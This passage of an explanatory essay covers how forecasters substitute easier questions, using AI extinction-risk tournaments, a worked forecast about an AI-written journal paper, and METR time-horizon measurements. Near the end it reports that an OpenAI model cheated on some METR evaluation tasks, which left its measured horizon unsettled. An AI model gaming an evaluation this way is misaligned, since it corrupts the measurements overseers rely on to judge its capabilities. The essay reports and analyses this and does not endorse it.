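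The inference also has a more basic problem, which is that benchmarks bear mainly on how soon somebody builds a powerful enough system. For AI to cause extinction, that system must also act in a way that kills people, and everyone else must fail to stop it. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even when superforecasters assumed the progress they had doubted, their median stayed below the experts' original 2%. The comparison is rough because the follow-up survey didn't define extinction, but most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives.

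In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says the best of these questions could be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Both groups already thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

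Few people in the original tournament changed their minds either, despite cash incentives to persuade others. Some participants blamed the format, in which they typed comments to mostly anonymous teammates and waited days for a reply. But Karger says members of the smaller project barely converged even after spending perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and coming to understand each other's arguments, which makes the format a less convincing explanation.

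### "How large does this danger feel?"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI median was 600,000 times lower than when the question asked for a percentage.

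One explanation is that people had a feeling about the danger but no probability in mind, and turned the feeling into whatever kind of number the form asked for. On a percentage scale, someone who thinks "very unlikely, but not impossible" will probably write 1 or 2, since few people are used to writing 0.00001%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". This is another reason to expect lower answers in the "1 in X" format, since people would need a rarer-sounding frequency to express the same worry.

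Besides changing the format, the follow-up showed people ten examples of probabilities, including the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). Those examples may have lowered people's answers, which would be anchoring rather than attribute substitution. To separate the two, a researcher could show everyone the same examples and vary only the format. Either way, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million seems to be a belief the public held before being asked.

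In comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of the institute's employees guessed that the effect would be weaker for experts and superforecasters, because the experts had mostly formed a view beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The tournament results offer some support for this. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so they were willing to give very small percentages and they paid attention to the date. However, they saw all the dates together, unlike the groups in Mellers's Assad experiment. Wording can still affect experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that AI researchers gave inconsistent answers when one version of a question asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and another asked for its probability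 by a given year.

Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Either a general sense of dread or a considered belief that governments handle emergencies badly would produce that pattern.

Feelings also affect how people read the results. Readers can easily take 20% to mean "AI is dangerous" and 0.12% to mean "AI is safe", and forget that both forecasts stop at 2100. Karger's two groups also forecast a wider set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including ones in which AI kills half of humanity. The concerned group put the chance of such a disaster at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, so much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about timing.

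### "Can I picture how it would happen?"

Many of the tournament's lower estimates rested on how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara. Others argued that an AI system would have no reason to search every remote island and jungle village. These are good arguments against an outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors, but they matter much less for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within five years. For such a catastrophe, Hadshar gives median probabilities of 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts.

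Forecasters substitute an easier question when they try to think of a method, can't, and conclude that none exists. A beginner at chess can be nearly certain of losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing any of the winning moves. Some forecasters in the tournament similarly argued that AGI could develop technologies that nobody has yet contemplated.

Suppose there are ten separate ways for AI to cause extinction, each with a 0.3% chance. Together they come to about 3%. A forecaster who can picture only three of them and adds up their chances will say 0.9%. Even if the reasoning about each one is sound, this estimate is less than a third of the total risk.

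Still, "something nobody has thought of" could be used to argue for any probability of any danger. It is a reason to leave some probability for unknown routes, but it doesn't show how much. The same substitution pushes the estimate up when a scenario is easy to imagine, as with the earthquake and the dam. We can't tell from the teams' written arguments whether each forecaster judged the probability or how easily they could imagine the outcome.

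### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a personal track record. Car insurers have past cases, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar cases or reliable theory for extinction from AI, so they regard estimates of it as judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers".

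Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show these judgments to be reliable, because mistakes about rare events barely affect a forecaster's score. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 1% floor affects only one question in a hundred and worsens the average score by about 0.0000003. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead.

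That figure assumes that the two answer different questions, in which case luck outweighs the tiny gap between them. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough with the other assumptions unchanged. The practical conclusion still holds, because the Good Judgment Project asked fewer than 500 questions in four years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to forecast it and because a high number has become a way to show commitment in some circles. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that estimates could also be too low for other reasons, but they set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

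One example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission put the chance of AI doom at 15% and called this optimistic. When an expert expresses a fear as a percentage and an official then interprets it as a mood, such as optimism, the percentage makes the judgment look more precise but adds little else.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) that people who avoid numbers are still forecasting. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk potentially "negligible", a word readers interpret differently, and that they expect restrictions on AI to increase the danger, without saying by how much. Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Metaculus community's probability of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45%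 in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion.

However, the Ukraine question had an answer within three months, so it doesn't address the objection about track records. Hickman's argument that using numbers forces people to be specific is stronger, and one of Hickman's own examples supports it, apparently by accident. In the example, someone puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which they think has a 1% chance of happening. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total. If the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead, nobody could have caught the mistake.

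## How to check that a forecast answers the question asked

A forecaster can check for attribute substitution in six steps, none of which relies on sensing that something is wrong.

1. Write down the event, the threshold, the date and the resolution criteria, which are the written rules that decide whether the event has happened.
2. Note the first answer that comes to mind, and name the question it answers.
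3. Unpack the question, for both a yes and a no.
4. Take the starting estimate from past cases or a trend.
5. Change the date and the wording, and see whether the answer moves as it should.
6. Record the forecast and the reasons for it.

The example here is "Will a paper written from scratch by an AI be accepted by a leading mathematics journal by 31 December 2027?"

### Writing the question and naming the first answer

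The event to forecast is an editor's final acceptance of the paper, so posting a proof online doesn't count. "Leading" can mean a fixed list of journals, such as the *Annals of Mathematics*, *Inventiones Mathematicae*, *Acta Mathematica* and the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*. "From scratch" is harder to define, but one workable rule is that people may choose the problem, submit the paper and pass on the referees' comments, while the AI has to find the proof and write every sentence. Somebody also has to confirm publicly that the work was done this way, or nobody could settle the question.

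The criteria should specify who may be named as the author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. If the question required the AI to be the named author, the answer would depend mostly on that policy, so the version used here allows a human to be the named author.

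AI has already proved famous theorems and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so a forecaster's first answer might be 90%. If their reason is that AI can obviously produce results these journals would want, then 90% is the answer to a different question, "Can AI do mathematics at this level?", which is no longer in much doubt. The remaining uncertainty is about the writing, the journals' rules and how long refereeing takes.

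### What yes and no would take

The answer is yes only if someone submits a suitable paper, a listed journal agrees to referee it, the paper satisfies the referees without a human rewriting it, and the journal accepts it before the deadline.

Poor writing is an obstacle. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* of a newsletter on AI and science that OpenAI's mathematical write-ups have incomplete citations and unclear proofs, and that in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao announced a shared online repository where volunteers revise them. Under the rule above, a paper that volunteers have rewritten no longer counts.

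The journals' rules are unsettled. Torres finds no consensus among mathematicians on credit and disclosure, and Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, urges journals to start requiring detailed statements of how authors used AI. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes the existing norm that authors should understand a paper's argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A human could do all of that for a paper an AI wrote, so the norm doesn't rule out a yes answer, but someone would have to be willing to do the work.

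The list of reasons the question could resolve as no includes some that a forecaster thinking only about ability would miss. AI companies don't need journals and may be content to publish proofs on their own websites. Mathematicians who care about a result may rewrite it before submitting it. A journal could also accept an AI-written paper whose human author doesn't disclose that an AI wrote it, and the question would still resolve as no.

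### Starting from past cases

Refereeing times vary widely. The *Annals* accepted Yitang Zhang's 2013 paper on gaps between prime numbers about five weeks after receiving it. Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, to the same journal in 1998, and it appeared in 2005. These are famous extremes, so neither is a good starting point. Journals commonly print when they received and accepted each paper, so a forecaster can take the last fifty papers and count how many were accepted within, say, nine months of being received. That count rightly leaves out rejected papers, because the last step is only to estimate how long acceptance takes for a paper good enough to get in.

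A computer-checked proof might shorten the wait because referees would not have to check the argument. They would still have to judge whether the result is important and whether the paper explains it well.

Suppose the forecaster settles on 80% for a suitable submission, 60% for a journal agreeing to referee it, 60% for satisfying the referees and 40% for acceptance in time. These numbers are only illustrative. Each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the forecaster can multiply them:

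0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 12%

### Changing the date and the wording

The next check is to move the deadline by two years and estimate the same steps again.

| Illustrative probabilities | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone submits a suitable paper | 80% | 95% |
| A listed journal agrees to referee it | 60% | 75% |
| It satisfies the referees without a human rewrite | 60% | 85% |
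| The journal accepts it in time | 40% | 95% |
| All four | 12% | 58% |

The constant-hazard formula would turn 12% over the next 13 months into about 29% over 37 months. The forecaster can justify the higher figure of 58% because refereeing takes up most of the shorter period, while both the writing and the rules have time to change in the longer one. Giving 12% for both dates would be scope insensitivity.

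Tetlock recommends this kind of check for events too rare to score. Someone who gives the same probability of being paralysed in a car accident in the next week and in the next year has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the right probability. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that a person could fail such a test and still be a fairly good forecaster. According to Mellers and colleagues, most studies find only a weak link between the coherence of people's judgments and their accuracy. But in some studies, giving more weight to coherent forecasters made a group's combined forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average.

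Another check is to reword the question. If "accepted by a leading journal" becomes "good enough for a leading journal", the rules and the refereeing time no longer matter, so the probability should rise a lot. If it barely changes, the forecaster was probably already answering the second question.

AI researchers have given very different answers to two similar questions. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. They also asked when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it called "full automation of labour". The median answers were 2047 and 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). An occupation is made up of tasks, so the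 second milestone should come at about the same time as the first, or sooner, but the respondents put it 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires companies to use the machines. But the survey's definitions of both milestones included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Perhaps respondents pictured whole professions disappearing and estimated when society would allow that, which would be attribute substitution. They may also have interpreted "occupation" more broadly than the researchers intended. The answers are now three years old, so the gap between the two dates is more useful than either date.

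It helps to record the forecast's four estimates as well as the total. If every journal on the list refuses AI-written papers in 2027, the forecaster will know that the second estimate was too high and will have learned little about the third.

### Using a proxy openly

A proxy is a measurable question that someone uses openly to inform a harder one. If X is the event in the target question and A is the event in the proxy, then

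P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A happens. Let A be "AI proves another famous theorem in 2027", and suppose the forecaster thinks this is 98% likely. If A happens, the forecaster gives the journal paper a 12% chance, and if it doesn't, 5%. The result is 0.12 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 12%. Someone who silently substitutes the proxy says 98%, which is the same as setting P(X|A) to 1 and P(X|not A) to 0. Writing out the formula makes the forecaster choose those two numbers, and few people would choose 1 and 0 on purpose.

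The 50% time horizon is a widely used proxy in AI forecasting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time, not how long the agent can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because the tasks require little background knowledge of a project, unlike most real work.

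In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has also begun testing judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A forecaster can still use time horizons, but P(X|A) has to account for these findings.

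### When the question is itself a substitute

People who write forecasting questions can ask about something easy to settle instead of what matters. Someone who asks the journal question, for example, probably wants to know whether AI can do research mathematics without people, but acceptance by a certain date also depends on editors and referees. A forecaster can therefore answer the question well and still tell that person little about what AI can do.

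*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives an example of this problem. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress asked how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030, a number that is easy to count but not closely connected to any decision. Vague concepts make the problem worse. The essay mentions at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI", and even "automation" is vague. Portable music players, for example, didn't automate concert halls, but they gave people another way to hear music.

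The essay suggests asking several overlapping questions, each covering part of a vague idea. Tetlock proposes much the same thing and calls these groups question clusters. He told the Edge class that a tournament question has to be narrow enough for someone to settle, so a big question needs a group of narrow ones. For AI and research mathematics, a cluster might combine the journal question with questions about how many new papers disclose AI-written proofs and whether mathematicians cite them. However, clusters take more work to write and can be dull to forecast.

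McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding narrow questions that bear on a big one. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and asked each for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which earlier events, each at least 10% likely, would change that probability substantially. The resulting diagram, called a conditional tree, branches at each event and shows the probability of extinction if the event happens and if it doesn't.

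The team turned the events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Multiplying the two estimates in effect gives the question's value of information, so an event that would change their minds a lot still scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. The team compared 13 of its questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average.

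One of the best questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems will take an action, such as freezing assets, that affects at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.27% for a well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test. But the scores are based on eight people's quick guesses about how they would change their minds, and nobody can check those guesses until the outcomes are known.

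A forecaster can also use a small tree to check the journal forecast. Suppose the overall probability is 12%, and there is a 30% chance that a listed journal will announce by March that it welcomes AI-written papers. If the forecast would rise to 20% after an announcement, it has to fall to about 8.6% without one, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.086 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12. A forecaster who would raise the forecast after an announcement but wouldn't lower it if none came by March has made a mistake.

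### Too many steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objects that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. He calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, had a 2% chance of winning it. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him about a 50% chance of surviving each.

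People make this mistake partly because they don't really imagine the earlier steps having happened. If Trump had survived the first three stages, that would have suggested Silver was wrong about Republican voters, and the later stages should have looked much easier. Similarly, if the *Annals* agrees to referee an AI-written paper, its editors have probably read enough to think the writing is good. The 60% chance of satisfying the referees should already account for that.

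People also forget that a question may resolve yes in more than one way. Suppose mathematicians submit five AI-written papers, and each has a 5% chance of satisfying the referees and being accepted in time, if the journals will consider such papers. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Multiplying this by the probabilities of the first two steps gives 11%, close to the earlier total. A forecaster who considered only one paper would have gotten 2.4%. The calculation assumes that the five papers succeed or fail independently, so the result is too high if referees share an objection to all of them.

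The reply to Yudkowsky is that multiplication is correct and the errors are in the probabilities people multiply. Giving up the list would leave the forecaster with only a first impression, which is where substitution starts. It makes more sense to keep the list, estimate the whole event directly as well, and look for the reason if the two estimates disagree. For four steps to give 50%, they would have to average about 84% each, so a forecaster who believes the event is a coin flip can ask which steps are that likely. Listing what would have to happen for the answer to be no also helps, because it shows that all five papers have to fail.

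### The right question, and still too low

A forecast can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. In January 2026, Cotra also forecast the longest 50% time horizon that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The question named a measure and a date, and Cotra started from a trend. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

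The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. If the horizon doubles every d years, after one year it will be 5 × 2^(1/d) hours, so the result depends heavily on which past trend the forecaster picks to estimate d.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 0.58 years | 16 hours |
| From 2024 | 0.32 years | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

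Cotra's rule of thumb of two doublings a year gave 20 hours, and Cotra raised that estimate a little in case progress had sped up. By February, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In a March post on Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra raised the guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours and concluded that the 2025 trend would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven years. The rule of thumb had come to mind more readily than the 2025 trend, much as a substitute does, but Cotra was still estimating the right quantity.

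METR updated its measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the January median was too low, and the trend from 2024 came closest. The revised guess of over 100 hours looks too high for that model.

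Some of the remaining uncertainty is about the measure itself. In June, METR couldn't settle on a figure for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the results: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if those runs are left out, and over 270 if cheating counts as success. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours would have been too high under the first rule and far too low under the other two, and few forecasters would have thought to specify which rule applied.

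Two reanalyses of METR's earlier data also suggest treating a precise number with care. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings may also not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

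### Does training help?

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from a randomised experiment in the Good Judgment Project, described in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016). In each of four years, the project assigned volunteers either to a course that took less than an hour or to no training. The course taught people to look for comparison classes (past cases similar to the one in the question), average independent estimates, update on new evidence and watch for common biases.

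Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better every year. In the first year, the average was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with the standard course. The project's version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. The improvement was modest but worthwhile for an hour of training, and it lasted a whole tournament season.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of the course's principles they had used. Using comparison classes was the only principle significantly associated with better accuracy. This supports starting from past cases, but the forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and questions that have good ones may be easier to forecast. The experiment tested the course as a whole, on geopolitical questions. It didn't measure attribute substitution, so it can't show that people improved because they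 stopped answering easier questions in place of the ones asked.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), a later analysis by Ville Satopää and colleagues, makes that explanation less certain. It separated bias, which pushes forecasts consistently in one direction, from noise, which scatters them for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and attributed much of the benefit of training to reduced noise rather than reduced bias. The course may still have reduced substitution, because substitution can produce noise if forecasters each answer a different easy question, depending on what is on their minds, like the students who had been asked about their dates. A course that got them all to start from the same past cases would reduce that noise. The finding would suggest that the course did little about substitution if substitution always pushed forecasts the same way.
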